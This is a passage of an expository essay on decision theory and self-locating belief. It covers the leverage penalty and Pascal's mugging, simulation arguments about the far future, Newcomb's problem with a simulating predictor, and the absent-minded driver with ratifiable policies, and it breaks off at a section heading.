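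With a prior of 1 in 77,000, evidence would still have to multiply the odds by more than 8,000 to raise the probability to 1 in 10. But the evidence no longer has to be astronomically strong, and some of it may come from undisputed facts. MacAskill himself considers our rapid economic growth the best evidence for our importance. If the economy grew by only 2% a year for another 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so fast growth can't last long. He thinks this makes it plausible that the most influential people live within the next few thousand years, but not that they are alive now.

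### The leverage penalty

MacAskill's prior falls as the number of people who might depend on us rises. Hanson had proposed a similar rule for Pascal's mugging, a more extreme case named by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI. In it, a stranger asks you for $5 and says that if you pay, he will use powers from outside our universe to save an enormous number of people. You doubt him, but he can always name a larger number. If your doubt does not grow as fast as the number, the expected value of paying eventually exceeds any price.

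Tomasik recounts that Hanson suggested giving a low prior to the claim that any one person can affect so many others. If N people depend on a single person's decision, someone picked at random from that world has only about a 1/N chance of being the decider. Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty. If the stranger's offer has a probability k/N of being genuine, for some constant k, then paying him saves an expected N × k/N = k people, however large a number he names.

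Yudkowsky also described what is wrong with it, which is that you would have to go on disbelieving the stranger whatever he did. Suppose he promises to save a googolplex of people (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) and opens a fiery portal in the sky to prove his power. If you put the chance of seeing such a thing through trickery or hallucination at one in 10¹⁵, the portal would multiply the odds in his favour by at most 10¹⁵, which makes no noticeable difference to a prior of one in a googolplex. More witnesses and miracles would not help, because you cannot reduce the chance that you are dreaming all of them to anything like one in a googolplex.

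The same problem arises with less fanciful claims. Bostrom has estimated that Earth's descendants might number 10⁵². If about 10¹⁰ people alive today could affect all of them, the penalty gives the claim that we are in that position a prior of about 10⁻⁴². In principle, 140 independent observations, each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, would be enough to overcome that prior. But if there is a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance that a common error produced all the observations, they can raise the probability only to about 10⁻²⁷. Astronomers and engineers could then never persuade us that humanity was able to settle the galaxy and that our choices would affect whether it did. It seems wrong to reject good evidence about rockets and planets because the conclusion would make us important.

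Among rules for self-locating belief, self-sampling from everyone who ever lives leads directly to the penalty, but thirding does not. Adding a googolplex of people who have never met the stranger leaves the number of people with exactly your evidence unchanged, so a thirder should doubt him only to the extent that other people face the same stranger, see the same portal, and are being deceived.

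Those people might exist. Tomasik argues that a universe with the resources for a googolplex of people could also hold a vast number of simulations, dreams and hoaxes in which someone seems to have power over that many people. If the number of these false cases grows in proportion to N, the chance that your case is genuine is again about k/N. This argument supports nearly the same conclusion as Hanson's rule, but it depends on a factual claim that could be wrong.

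### When simulations multiply with the future

Tomasik applies this reasoning mainly to people who want to do as much good as possible. Many of them believe that the far future matters so much more than the present that near-term effects are negligible, a view he calls future fanaticism. He replies that a civilisation with a larger future can run more simulations of its past, so the larger the future seems, the less likely you are to be in a position to affect it.

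Take the amount of conscious experience on Earth over the next century or so as one unit, and let the future of a real civilisation contain n units. Suppose that a fraction F of this goes into simulating planets like ours, just before they colonise space. There are then F × n simulated Earths for each real one, and your chance of being on a real one is 1/(1 + Fn). Assume that the simulations end soon after our era, so that only people on a real Earth can affect the far future. The expected size of the future within your reach is

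n / (1 + Fn)

If F is one in a million, this gives:

| Size of the future (n) | Simulated Earths per real one | Chance that yours is real | Expected future within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1 | 1/2 | 500,000 |
| 10⁹ | 1,000 | 1/1,001 | about 999,000 |
| 10¹² | 1,000,000 | about 10⁻⁶ | just under 1,000,000 |
| 10³⁰ | 10²⁴ | about 10⁻²⁴ | just under 1,000,000 |

Once simulations are common, making the future a thousand times larger also makes you a thousand times less likely to be real, so the size of the future multiplied by the probability that you are real never exceeds 1/F. Helping people and animals nearby, however, does some good on simulated Earths too, provided that the simulation lasts long enough and includes those being helped.

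Tomasik then adjusts for two differences between the far future and the present. A discount, D, reflects how much harder it is to help someone in the far future. He sets it at 1/1,000, partly because we can barely tell whether an act will do good or harm over such a long time, and partly because later generations may undo it. A multiplier, T, reflects how much more intense future experiences might be, and how much more control we might have over them. He sets it at 10,000. For a very large future, the value of working for the far future, relative to helping in the near term, is approximately

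T × D / F = 10,000 × (1/1,000) × 1,000,000 = 10⁷

So on Tomasik's estimates, work for the far future is still ten million times as important as near-term help. If n is 10³⁰ and nobody runs simulations, the ratio is 10³¹, so the argument reduces it by a factor of 10²⁴ but doesn't reverse the conclusion. More simulations alone could not reverse it, because F cannot exceed 1 and T × D is 10. Near-term help matters more only if T × D is smaller than F. For example, if T = 1, D = 1/100,000 and F = 1/10,000, near-term help is worth ten times as much as work for the far future. Tomasik says all these inputs are guesses and concludes only that the question deserves more research.

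Some objections amount to different values of F. If most simulations continue into a long future of their own, only a tiny part of what civilisations compute concerns our era, and F is close to zero. Tomasik thinks it unreasonable to be confident of that, since a civilisation could run a great many short simulations with the computing power needed for one long one. Someone might instead hold that a thousand identical lives matter no more than one. The good you do on simulated Earths would then count for much less, but so would any duplicate lives in the far future.

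### Acting as if you are real

Tomasik quotes a remark by Michael Vassar about a man who believes he is Napoleon, when everybody else with that belief is in a mental institution. Vassar says the man should still act like Napoleon, because if he is Napoleon, his actions matter a great deal.

Sometimes this is good advice. Suppose that acting like Napoleon makes the real Napoleon better off by 1,000,000 units and each patient worse off by 50. If there are 10,000 patients, someone who knows only that he is one of these 10,001 men should act like Napoleon, since the expected value is (1,000,000 − 500,000)/10,001, or about +50. With 100,000 patients, the expected value is about −40, so he should not. The two options are equally good at 20,000 patients. If acting like Napoleon did not make the patients worse off, any chance of being the real one would be enough to justify it.

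The advice therefore depends on what you would give up if you were not real, and on whether the number of people in your apparent position grows with the stakes. In the table above, that number grows in exact proportion to the stakes, so a larger future adds almost nothing to the case for acting as if you are real. This changes if you doubt that anybody runs such simulations. Suppose n is 10¹², and you are 99% confident that F is one in a million and give a 1% chance that it is zero. A halfer keeps these odds, so she has at least a 1% chance of being on a real Earth with the whole future ahead of her. The expected future within her reach is then about 0.01 × 10¹², or ten billion units. If n were a thousand times larger, this figure would be too, and she would be a future fanatic again.

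A thirder gives the world with simulations about a million times more weight, so her credence that nobody runs simulations falls to about one in 100 million. The expected size of the future she can affect is then about 1.01 million units, and making n larger hardly changes that size.

Tomasik reaches the thirder's result by thinking of himself as all his copies at once, since whatever he decides, they decide too. He therefore doesn't need to ask which copy he is. Each real copy that works for the future can affect all n units. Each copy that helps its neighbours affects one unit, whether it is real or simulated, and there are about 990,000 copies in expectation for every real one. The ratio is 10¹² to 990,000, again about 1.01 million. Acting as if you are real because of the stakes is therefore best supported for a halfer who considers only what her own copy can do. A thirder, or someone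 who chooses for all her copies, has to weigh the one large future against the good that the same choice could do on every simulated Earth.

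## Newcomb's problem when the predictor simulates you

In Tomasik's examples, people on a simulated Earth cannot affect the real future, but a person simulated by a predictor can, because the predictor acts on what that person chooses. If you are facing the boxes in Newcomb's problem and might be that simulated person, your choice might cause the million dollars to be in the real box. This is a reason to take only one box even under CDT, which usually recommends taking both.

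David Lewis wrote in 1979 that the best way to predict whether he would take the thousand was to make a replica of him, put it in a replica of his predicament, and see what it did. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others described this process without noticing that the person choosing might be the replica. Aaronson noticed this in a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, and recommended taking one box. Neal published the same idea in 2006, about twenty years after writing a paper on it that the journal *Mind* rejected. His 2026 paper on Newcomb's problem works out the payoffs in detail.

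### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. A predictor can be almost perfectly accurate only by simulating the person's deliberation in detail.
2. The simulated person is conscious, and nothing in her experience tells her that she is a simulation.
3. Even if she is the simulation, she wants the original to receive as much money as possible.
4. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty.

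Aaronson argues that the predictor would have to simulate you, using a story about someone whose mind wanders in front of the boxes. The predictor reminds him of a smug counsellor at summer camp who scolded him for hiding candy bars. He counts the letters in the camp's name, the counsellor's name and "candy bar", gets an odd number, and settles on one box because opening only one would be odd. A predictor could foresee this choice only by also foreseeing the memory and the counting. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", meaning that anyone who could predict this choice could predict anything else about you. The term comes from computer science, where solving a "complete" problem would let you solve a whole class of others.

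The claim that the simulated person is conscious assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. If functionalism is true, a detailed enough simulation of someone thinks and feels as she does. So she cannot prove she is the original by pinching herself, because the simulation would do and feel the same.

None of this requires a choice to affect the past. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, an online post whose author arrived at the argument independently, sets out the order of events. The predictor scans the participant, runs the simulation in front of imaginary boxes, sees what it chooses, and fills the real boxes. The original starts to choose only after that. The simulation's choice has an ordinary, forward effect on what is in the box, which the original's choice can no longer change. When a reader objected that this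 still amounted to backward causation, the 2006 paper's author replied that CDT can treat the original and the simulation as two people making two decisions, although, unusually, neither knows which of them she is. He compared this to knowing that you are descended from a famous person, but not whether you are a grandchild or a great-grandchild.

### The threshold

Neal lists what the original receives in each of the four situations that the person choosing might be in:

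| | You are the original, and the simulation took one box | You are the original, and the simulation took both | You are the simulation, and the original will take one box | You are the simulation, and the original will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Advantage of one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

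Taking both boxes is no longer dominant, since it is worse whenever you are the simulation. The advantage of one box depends on which of the two you are, but not on what the other one does. If your credence in being the simulation is c, CDT therefore values the advantage of one box at

$1,000,000 × c − $1,000 × (1 − c) = $1,001,000 × c − $1,000

This is positive when c is greater than 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Neal sets c at 1/2, because there is one original and one simulation and nothing you know suggests which you are. The advantage of taking one box is then $499,500.

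This calculation does not use the predictor's accuracy, R, but Neal's calculation for EDT does, giving one box an advantage of $999,000 × R. When R is close to 1, this is about twice the CDT figure, because EDT also counts your choice as evidence of what the other person chooses. Neal explains the factor of two by noting that two people make the choice. If both take one box instead of two, each contributes $499,500 in expectation, for a total of $999,000.

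Neal assumes that you know the predictor uses a simulation, but the threshold is so low that a small probability is enough. Let s be your probability that he simulates you once, before you consider how many people would then be in your position. A halfer's credence in being the simulation is s/2, and a thirder's is s/(1 + s). A halfer should therefore take one box if s is above about 0.2%, and a thirder if it is above about 0.1%. Someone who rejects dividing credence equally between duplicates can also accept the conclusion if her credence in being the simulation is at least a little over 0.1%.

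The threshold is low because one prize is so much larger than the other. Some writers use prizes that differ by a factor of only ten. Dr. Evil's stakes have the same ratio, so the thresholds are the same as his, and s must be above 2/11 for a halfer and 1/10 for a thirder.

The simulation argument also answers a well-known argument for taking both boxes. Nozick imagined a friend who can see into the opaque box. Whatever the friend sees, he would want you to take both boxes, so it seems you should follow the advice you know he would give. Neal replies that if you are the simulation, your friend may not be there at all, and that if he is there and understands the situation, he will recommend taking only the opaque box. Presumably he would have to allow that the predictor might be simulating him too.

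### Does accurate prediction require a simulation?

Several readers of Aaronson's post objected that the predictor needs to forecast only one choice, and that perhaps only a small part of the brain determines it. Aaronson answered that you could base the choice on any memory or feeling you liked, so a predictor who is always right must be able to account for all of them. Another reader replied that people have limited computing power and can't base a decision on just anything. Aaronson then made the weaker claim that the predictor has to reproduce you at least at the moment of choice, along with whatever your choice might depend on.

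Aaronson's argument works best for someone whose choice depends on stray thoughts, which may not be true of many people. One reader pointed out that if his solution became famous, a predictor could forecast one-boxing by checking that a person knew and accepted it, without simulating anybody. CDT would then favour taking both boxes again. So a near-perfect record does not by itself show that the predictor simulates people. But it does make simulation more likely, and with the usual prizes a small probability of being simulated is enough for CDT to favour one-boxing.

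Neal thinks that statistics about groups could give good predictions, but that an accuracy of 99.99%, for example, would require a simulation. Some people's choices depend on whether a particular memory surfaces while they are thinking, or whether their pencil breaks during a calculation, so the predictor would have to simulate the room as well as the person. In classical physics, he could measure everything as precisely as he liked. In quantum physics, no one can copy an unknown quantum state without disturbing it, so a perfect simulation of a person is impossible. A good simulation might still be possible if thought depends only on larger features of the brain. Neal suspects that a good simulation is possible, but that for some people it would have a significant chance of choosing differently. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) treats the limits on scanning, copying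 and predicting brains as a major unsolved scientific question.

The source of the predictor's errors matters more than Neal's formula suggests. If the simulation sometimes chooses differently from the original, the advantage for CDT is still $499,500, because the simulation's choice still settles what goes in the box. But Neal also considers a perfect simulation followed by a careless assistant who sometimes fills the box wrongly. If the assistant gets it wrong 30% of the time, the simulation's choice changes the chance of a full box by only 40 percentage points. The advantage of one box is then

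½ × 0.4 × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $199,500

CDT still recommends taking one box, but the advantage shrinks as the assistant becomes less accurate, and it disappears when he is nearly as likely to be wrong as right.

A predictor might also have a perfect record because he cheats. One of Aaronson's readers thought it simpler to assume he is a skilled magician who changes the contents after people choose. That would be an even more direct reason to take one box under CDT. Even without a simulation, if the chance of such a trick is above 1/1,000, the expected gain from one-boxing is more than the $1,000 it costs.

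### Predictors who use genes and habits

Now suppose the predictor never simulates anyone. He sorts people into categories by their genes, education or habits, and bases his forecast on how often people in each category take one box. Neal would take both boxes in this case, even if the predictor were accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking only one. Nothing you think while deliberating can affect the forecast. Your choice is correlated with it only because you share traits with the people whose choices the predictor studied.

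Neal starts from a case that resembles Nozick's story about the inherited gene, and in which most people accept this reasoning. Susan enjoys smoking, and she believes that smoking does not cause cancer but that a certain lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer. It seems clear that she should smoke. Followers of EDT usually agree, for the same reason they could let Nozick's son become an academic. Susan's desire to smoke already gives her the evidence about the lesion that smoking would. This reply is known as the tickle defence.

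Neal then removes the desire that Susan could notice. In his version, everybody wants to smoke and knows the facts, but the lesion affects which decision rule people follow. People with the lesion tend to use a rule, perhaps CDT, that leads them to smoke. Deciding to smoke is now evidence of the lesion, so under EDT it seems better not to smoke, but Neal thinks the reason for smoking is as good as before. Some philosophers have objected that a lesion could not affect which decision rule a rational person uses. Neal replies that careful people often get decision theory wrong, as decades of debate about Newcomb's problem show.

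His next case is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem. The predictor makes the same forecast for everybody, and puts the million in the opaque box only if most people would take one box. You know that either 80% or 20% of them would, but not which, and you consider yourself typical. If you start with even odds, choosing one box makes you 80% confident that the opaque box is full, and choosing both makes you 80% confident that it is empty. Under EDT, taking one box is worth $800,000 and taking both is worth $201,000. But everyone finds the same thing in the opaque box, so people who take both always leave with $1,000 more than people who take one.

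People who take one box are most impressed by the fact that one-boxers leave the standard problem with more money on average. In the impersonal problem, the predictor treats everyone in a category by the same rule, so within each category those who take both boxes average $1,000 more than those who take one. One-boxers still do better overall because more of them belong to categories for which the predictor usually fills the box, but taking one box doesn't move you into one of those categories. Someone could therefore reject CDT's advice in the standard problem and still accept it in the impersonal one.

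You may not know which category matters. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in diet, religion and reading. The predictor is right 80% of the time, and might be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. Neal thinks that if you knew exactly how your choice was connected to the forecast, it would be obvious that you should take both boxes. He reasons that this is true of every possible connection, so you should also take both boxes when you don't know which one is real.

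The philosopher Arif Ahmed rejects this inference. Your choice is evidence about the box before you learn which connection applies, but not afterwards. He therefore regards choosing before and choosing after as different problems, and sees nothing wrong with answering them differently.

Neal answers with a case about paying for information, based on a story by the philosopher John Pollock. Suppose a gene accounts for the predictor's success, and after he has filled the boxes you unexpectedly get the chance to pay $500 to test yourself for it. Once you know the result, your choice gives you no more evidence about what is in the box, so both EDT and CDT recommend taking both boxes. Neal thinks you should save the $500 and take both boxes now.

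EDT can recommend paying for the test. Suppose the predictor's accuracy is 80% and you already expect to take one box, so your credence that the box is full is 0.8. Paying $500 for the test and then taking both boxes is worth $800,500, while taking one box without the test is worth $800,000. EDT therefore recommends buying the test even though its result could not change what you did next. If your credence that the box is full were only 0.5, EDT would recommend refusing the test even if it were free. Ahmed can accept both recommendations, because on his view the test changes what your choice is evidence of. They are still strange enough to count against using EDT here.

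So Neal uses the same theory to recommend taking one box when the predictor simulates you and both boxes when it relies on categories. The recommendations differ because a simulated deliberation, which might be yours, takes place before the predictor fills the box, whereas a predictor that relies on categories has certainly filled it before you deliberate.

### Simulations that are not conscious, or do not care

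If functionalism is false, the simulation might be a philosophical zombie, which behaves like a person but has no experiences. In that case, you would know you were not the simulation, because you have experiences. Neal thinks you should then treat the predictor like one who uses categories, and take both boxes.

The zombie would go through the same steps, "conclude" that it was conscious and choose both boxes, so the predictor would leave the real box empty. A causal decision theorist can accept this outcome, as she does in the ordinary problem, because nothing she does could have changed it. But she needs to be very sure that the simulation is a zombie. Suppose she is a halfer who knows that there is one simulation, and f is her probability that it is conscious. Her credence that she is the simulation is then f/2, and she should take one box unless f is below about 0.2%. Few people who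 have thought about consciousness could be that confident that functionalism is wrong.

It is harder to justify the premise that the simulation cares about the original. The simulation will never spend any of the money, because the predictor will presumably switch it off soon after it chooses. If you wouldn't care about the original after learning that you were the simulation, your choice matters to you only if you are the original. CDT then recommends taking both boxes for the usual reason. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* acknowledges that the argument may fail here, but suggests that anyone designing an agent would want it to help its original.

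Neal considers such indifference bizarre, since the simulation's thoughts are almost identical to the original's and neither can be sure which one she is. He even doubts that the attitude is coherent. Who you are changes from minute to minute, so if you cared only about "me" and not about people who closely resemble you, you would have no reason to care about your future self.

This last argument is too quick. An egoist can say she cares about her future self because that person will develop out of the person she is now. The original doesn't develop out of the simulation. Both developed out of the person the predictor scanned, which makes them more like twins. Dr. Evil's selfishness led him to surrender because he might be the one tortured. A selfish simulation faces no such penalty, since it gets nothing whether the real box is full or empty.

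But most people are not that selfish, and the argument works with very little concern for the original. Suppose that, as the simulation, you would value a dollar for the original w times as much as you would if you were the original. If you are equally likely to be either, taking one box is better when w is above 1/1,000. You need no sympathy for the original if, as in Neal's example, you had always planned to give the money to charity, because you want the charity to get it whoever you are. Aaronson builds the concern into the problem by stipulating that the goal is to maximise what the real you earns.

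Moderate doubts about several premises do not change the answer either. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that the predictor simulates you and a 50% chance that any simulation would be conscious. If you are a halfer, your credence that you are the simulation is then 2.5%. Suppose also that, if you were the simulation, you would care only a tenth as much about the original's money as the original does. One-boxing then has an expected gain equivalent to $2,500 for the original and an expected cost of $975, so it is still better. Strict egoists, and people who are almost certain that simulations cannot be conscious, should take both boxes.

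### When the predictor runs several simulations

Neal also argues that choosing at random may be best if the simulations are somewhat unreliable and the predictor runs several to improve his forecast. Neal finds Nozick's rule against randomising as odd as a rule against using logarithms.

With one simulation, randomising gains nothing. If you take one box with probability p, and so does the simulation, the expected payoff is

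$1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p)

This is highest when p is 1. Now suppose that the predictor runs three simulations, each of which randomises independently, and fills the box if at least two of them take one box. The chance of a full box is 3p² − 2p³. As p drops slightly below 1, this chance hardly changes, because one simulation that takes both boxes will be outvoted. The original meanwhile gains a small chance of an extra $1,000. With more simulations, the original can take both boxes more often without much risk of an empty box. Under the same majority rule, the best values of p are:

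| Number of simulations | Best probability of taking one box | Expected gain over always taking one box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0 |
| 3 | 0.9998 | $0.08 |
| 11 | 0.946 | $45 |
| 101 | 0.703 | $287 |

CDT can reach the same policy by reasoning as an agent who doesn't know whether it is the original or a simulation. With 11 simulations, you have a credence of 11/12 in being one of them. In that case, your choice matters only if the other ten split evenly, which has a probability of about 0.00009 when each takes one box with probability 0.946. Choosing one box therefore has an expected benefit of about $83. It also has an expected cost of about $83, because there is a 1 in 12 chance that you are the original and would lose $1,000. The two choices are equally good, so you have no reason to depart from the policy.

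But the same reasoning can also support a bad policy when several copies share control over the prediction, because CDT's advice then depends on what you expect the other copies to do. If you expect them all to take both boxes, your choice alone would not get the opaque box filled, so CDT gives you no reason to take only that box.

Randomising also fails if the predictor can reproduce the results. Neal points out that a detailed simulation might include the coin you toss, or a mental substitute such as adding up the digits of your phone number to see whether the total is even. If every copy gets the same result, they all make the same choice, and it is best to take one box every time.

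### Telling whether you are the simulation

If you could tell whether you were the simulation or the original, you could do even better. You would take one box as the simulation, so that the predictor filled the real one, and then take both as the original and leave with $1,001,000. CDT recommends this because the simulation can affect what is in the box and the original cannot. The predictor would then be wrong about you every time, so he can remain accurate only if he keeps you from telling which one you are.

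The predictor does not have to hide perfectly whether you are the simulation. Suppose a green light is always on in the real room, but a fault means that it comes on in only one of every 500 simulations. If you see the light, your credence in being the simulation falls from 1/2 to 1/501. This is still above 1/1,001, so CDT recommends taking one box. If the light comes on in only one of every 5,000 simulations, your credence falls to 1/5,001 and CDT recommends taking both. In that case, the simulated you almost always sees no light, knows that she is a simulation, and takes one box. The predictor therefore fills the opaque box and is wrong about you 99.98% of the time. If you start with even odds of being the simulation, a clue changes what CDT recommends to the original only if it is more than 1,000 times as likely to appear in the real room as in the simulation.

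To keep such clues out, the predictor has to simulate the real room closely and isolate it from the outside world. He must also finish the simulation before the original begins to deliberate. Neal suggests that the predictor could use a very fast computer, or slow down time for the original by placing her in a strong gravitational field, which is physically possible but utterly impractical.

Simulation would be much easier if the participant were a program. The predictor could copy the program's state exactly, run the copy in the same artificial surroundings on a faster machine, and predict the choice perfectly. Neal considers this an interesting problem but a different one from Newcomb's, which is about how humans should choose. He isn't sure that the right choice would be the same for an artificial intelligence, partly because two identical runs might produce two conscious beings or only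 one. If they produce two, he asks whether a computer that performs every operation twice to catch errors also contains two.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies games between programs that can watch a simulation of themselves playing together before they choose. Its main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The paper assumes that simulated players care only about the payoffs in the real game.

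Running one simulation does not help, because the method works only if players cannot tell whether they are real. Players who have just watched a simulation know that they are real, because the simulated players had nothing to watch. They also know that defecting can no longer influence anyone, so they defect.

Kovarik and colleagues fix this by letting the simulated players watch a simulation too, whose players watch another, and so on. At each level there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device doesn't run another simulation, so the chain eventually ends. A player who has watched several nested simulations can't tell whether she is real or in a simulation that others are watching. However many she has seen, there is a 1% chance that she is real and a 99% chance that she is in a simulation. Halfers and thirders agree on these figures, because each run contains at most one stage at which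 she has seen that many simulations.

Suppose both players defect if they have seen someone defect, and cooperate otherwise. Let each player get 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 5 for defecting against a cooperator. A player who defects gains 2 if she is real. If she is simulated, everyone above her sees it and defects, so her real counterpart gets 1 instead of 3. With a 0.01 probability of being real, her expected change is 0.01 × 2 − 0.99 × 2, or −1.96, so she should cooperate. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated one, in which the deepest simulation corresponds to the first round. It therefore also allows the unfair bargains possible in repeated games. For example, one player could threaten to defect unless the other lets herself be exploited whenever the number of simulations they have watched is divisible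 by ten.

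## When causal reasoning recovers the best policy

A causal decision theorist who may be the predictor's simulation can end up choosing in line with the best ex ante policy. Economists had already found this kind of agreement in a problem about forgetting that involves no predictor.

### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The second highway exit takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The two intersections look the same, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other, so he cannot plan to act differently at each.

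He can plan to randomise. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². The ex ante value of the policy is

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. That is the best policy, worth 4/3. Always continuing is worth 1, always exiting is worth 0, and tossing a fair coin is worth 1.25.

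Suppose he has adopted this policy and finds himself at an intersection. A thirder's credence in being at each intersection is proportional to the expected number of visits to it. The driver always visits the first intersection and visits the second with probability 2/3, so a thirder's credence that he is at the first is 3/5. A halfer gives each complete trip its prior probability and divides that probability equally among the intersections on the trip. One trip in three ends at the first exit, and the rest include both intersections, so a halfer's credence that he is at the first is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3, or 2/3.

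CDT evaluates what he does now while holding fixed what he would do at the other intersection. If he is at the first, exiting gives him 0, and continuing takes him to the second, where his policy is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. If he is at the second, exiting gives him 4 and continuing gives him 1.

| | Credence that this is the first intersection | Value of exiting now | Value of continuing now |
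|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 3/5 | 8/5 | 8/5 |
| Halfing | 2/3 | 4/3 | 5/3 |

The thirder is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from his policy. The halfer would rather continue. A policy is ratifiable if a causal decision theorist who expects to follow it everywhere else sees no gain in deviating from it here. Equivalently, every act the policy gives positive probability must be at least as good as every alternative. For a causal thirder, the only ratifiable policy is to continue with probability 2/3. For a causal halfer, it is to continue with probability of about 0.743. The halfer's policy is worth 1.316 ex ante, slightly less than the 1.333 from continuing with probability 2/3.

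Randomising is essential here. If the driver has to do the same thing every time, neither of his two plans is ratifiable. His best plan is never to exit, but at an intersection he then has credence 1/2 that he is at the second, so exiting is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. If he plans always to exit, any intersection he reaches must be the first, and he should continue.

Piccione and Rubinstein called the case a paradox because they first assumed that a driver who reconsiders at an intersection is choosing p for both intersections at once. With a credence of 3/5 that he is at the first, he would want to continue with probability only 1/3. But his credences depend on his policy, and he would keep the policy that produced them only if it is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth 1.185 ex ante. A follower of EDT reasons this way if his choice now is conclusive evidence of what he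 does at the other intersection. Combined with thirding, this counts the longer trips twice, because thirding already gives them double weight for containing two decisions, and EDT then credits each decision with the effects of both. A halfer who follows EDT avoids the double count and chooses the best policy.

| Probability of continuing | Thirding | Halfing |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.667 | 0.743 |
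| EDT | 0.444 | 0.667 |

So the driver can reach the best policy with either rule for self-locating belief if he pairs it with the right decision theory. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies both pairs, using the version of halfing that Bostrom applied to Sleeping Beauty.

Game theorists have disagreed about how much a driver at an intersection controls. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. They hold that the driver can determine his action only at the intersection where he is, although he knows he would reason the same way at the other one. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, reply that it is just as mysterious for him to assume that a change of mind is a one-time event that doesn't affect what he does later in identical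 circumstances. This is much the same disagreement as the one between CDT and EDT in Newcomb's problem, and the arithmetic cannot settle it.

### Why thirding works

CDT agrees with the best policy whatever the driver's payoffs are. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that if an agent may face the same choice several times and cannot tell the occasions apart, every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable for a causal thirder. The proof also covers exact copies of an agent, because it applies equally whether one forgetful person acts twice or two indistinguishable people act once each.

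To see why, suppose the agent's policy is π and the expected number of times that it or a copy faces the choice is M. Now let every copy move a small amount of probability, ε, from π to some act a. The chance that two copies deviate in the same run is of order ε², which is negligible when ε is small. The change in ex ante value is therefore ε times a sum over the possible positions, in which each term is the expected number of copies in that position multiplied by what is gained if one copy there chooses a. A thirder's credence in each position is the expected number of copies in it divided by M. It follows that

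expected gain from choosing a now = (1/M) × (rate at which ex ante value rises as the policy moves towards a)

For the driver, M is 1 + p, and a causal thirder values continuing over exiting by (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), which is the slope of V divided by M. At the best policy, no small shift in the policy can raise the ex ante value, so a causal thirder values no act above following the policy. Under halfing, the causal value is not generally proportional to the slope of V, because halfing does not weight positions by the expected number of copies in them. If every possible run contains the same number of copies, the two rules give the same credences and a causal halfer does equally well.

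Dividing by M changes the size of the expected gain but never its sign. *The Forgetful Passenger*, by the same three authors as *The Absent-Minded Driver*, gives an example. A passenger who cannot tell intersections apart may buy a $30 ticket at each one, and every ticket pays $100 if the trip ends at C. Half of all trips end at A after one intersection, a quarter at B after two, and a quarter at C after two. A ticket bought at the start would lose $5 on average, since only a quarter of trips end at C. But a passenger who buys at every intersection makes an average profit of $5 per trip, because trips to C give him two winning tickets. A thirder at an intersection has credence 1/3 that the trip will end at C, so he values the ticket at $33.33 and expects a profit of $3.33 on it. He buys an average of 1.5 tickets per trip, so his expected profit per trip is 1.5 × $3.33, or $5.

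### Worse policies can be ratifiable too

Every optimal policy is ratifiable, but some ratifiable policies are not optimal. Suppose someone wakes twice, cannot tell the wakings apart, and presses a left or a right button each time. She gets 2 if she presses right both times, 1 if she presses left both times, and nothing if she mixes them. Always pressing right is best. But if she expects to press left at the other waking, she gets 1 by pressing left at this one and nothing by pressing right, so always pressing left is also ratifiable.

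A third ratifiable policy is to press right with probability 1/3. If the probability of pressing right is r, the ex ante value is 2r² + (1 − r)², which has zero slope at r = 1/3, where it reaches its minimum of 2/3. A causal thirder who expects to follow this policy is therefore indifferent between the buttons and has no reason to change policy, even though it is the worst one available.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that the ratifiable policies for a causal thirder are exactly the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker points of the ex ante value, the points that meet the standard first-order conditions for a constrained maximum. These conditions depend only on how the value changes close to a policy, so a policy can meet them even if a very different policy has a higher value. A halfer who follows EDT would press right, since she compares whole policies for the situation she is in. But she can also settle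 on a policy that isn't the best if the problem contains two or more distinguishable situations, because she changes her policy for one of them while holding her policy for the others fixed.

An agent could compute the best policy and then confirm that it is ratifiable, but computing it is hard in general. Tewolde and colleagues show that deciding whether any policy reaches a given value is NP-hard, even in some problems with only one kind of situation, so there is probably no method that is both fast and reliable for every problem. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests algorithms on 61 problems, including some in which an agent cannot tell a simulated test from real deployment. A commercial solver that guarantees the best policy finished only on tiny problems. Methods that look for a ratifiable policy could handle much larger ones. The fastest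 were usually those based on "regret matching", which shifts probability towards acts that would have done better so far. The policies they found were at least as good as those found by gradient methods, but were not guaranteed to be the best.

A causal thirder who has adopted the best policy can therefore use the theorem to justify keeping it. To choose that policy over other ratifiable ones, she still has to compare them ex ante.

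### A predictor who is right 75% of the time

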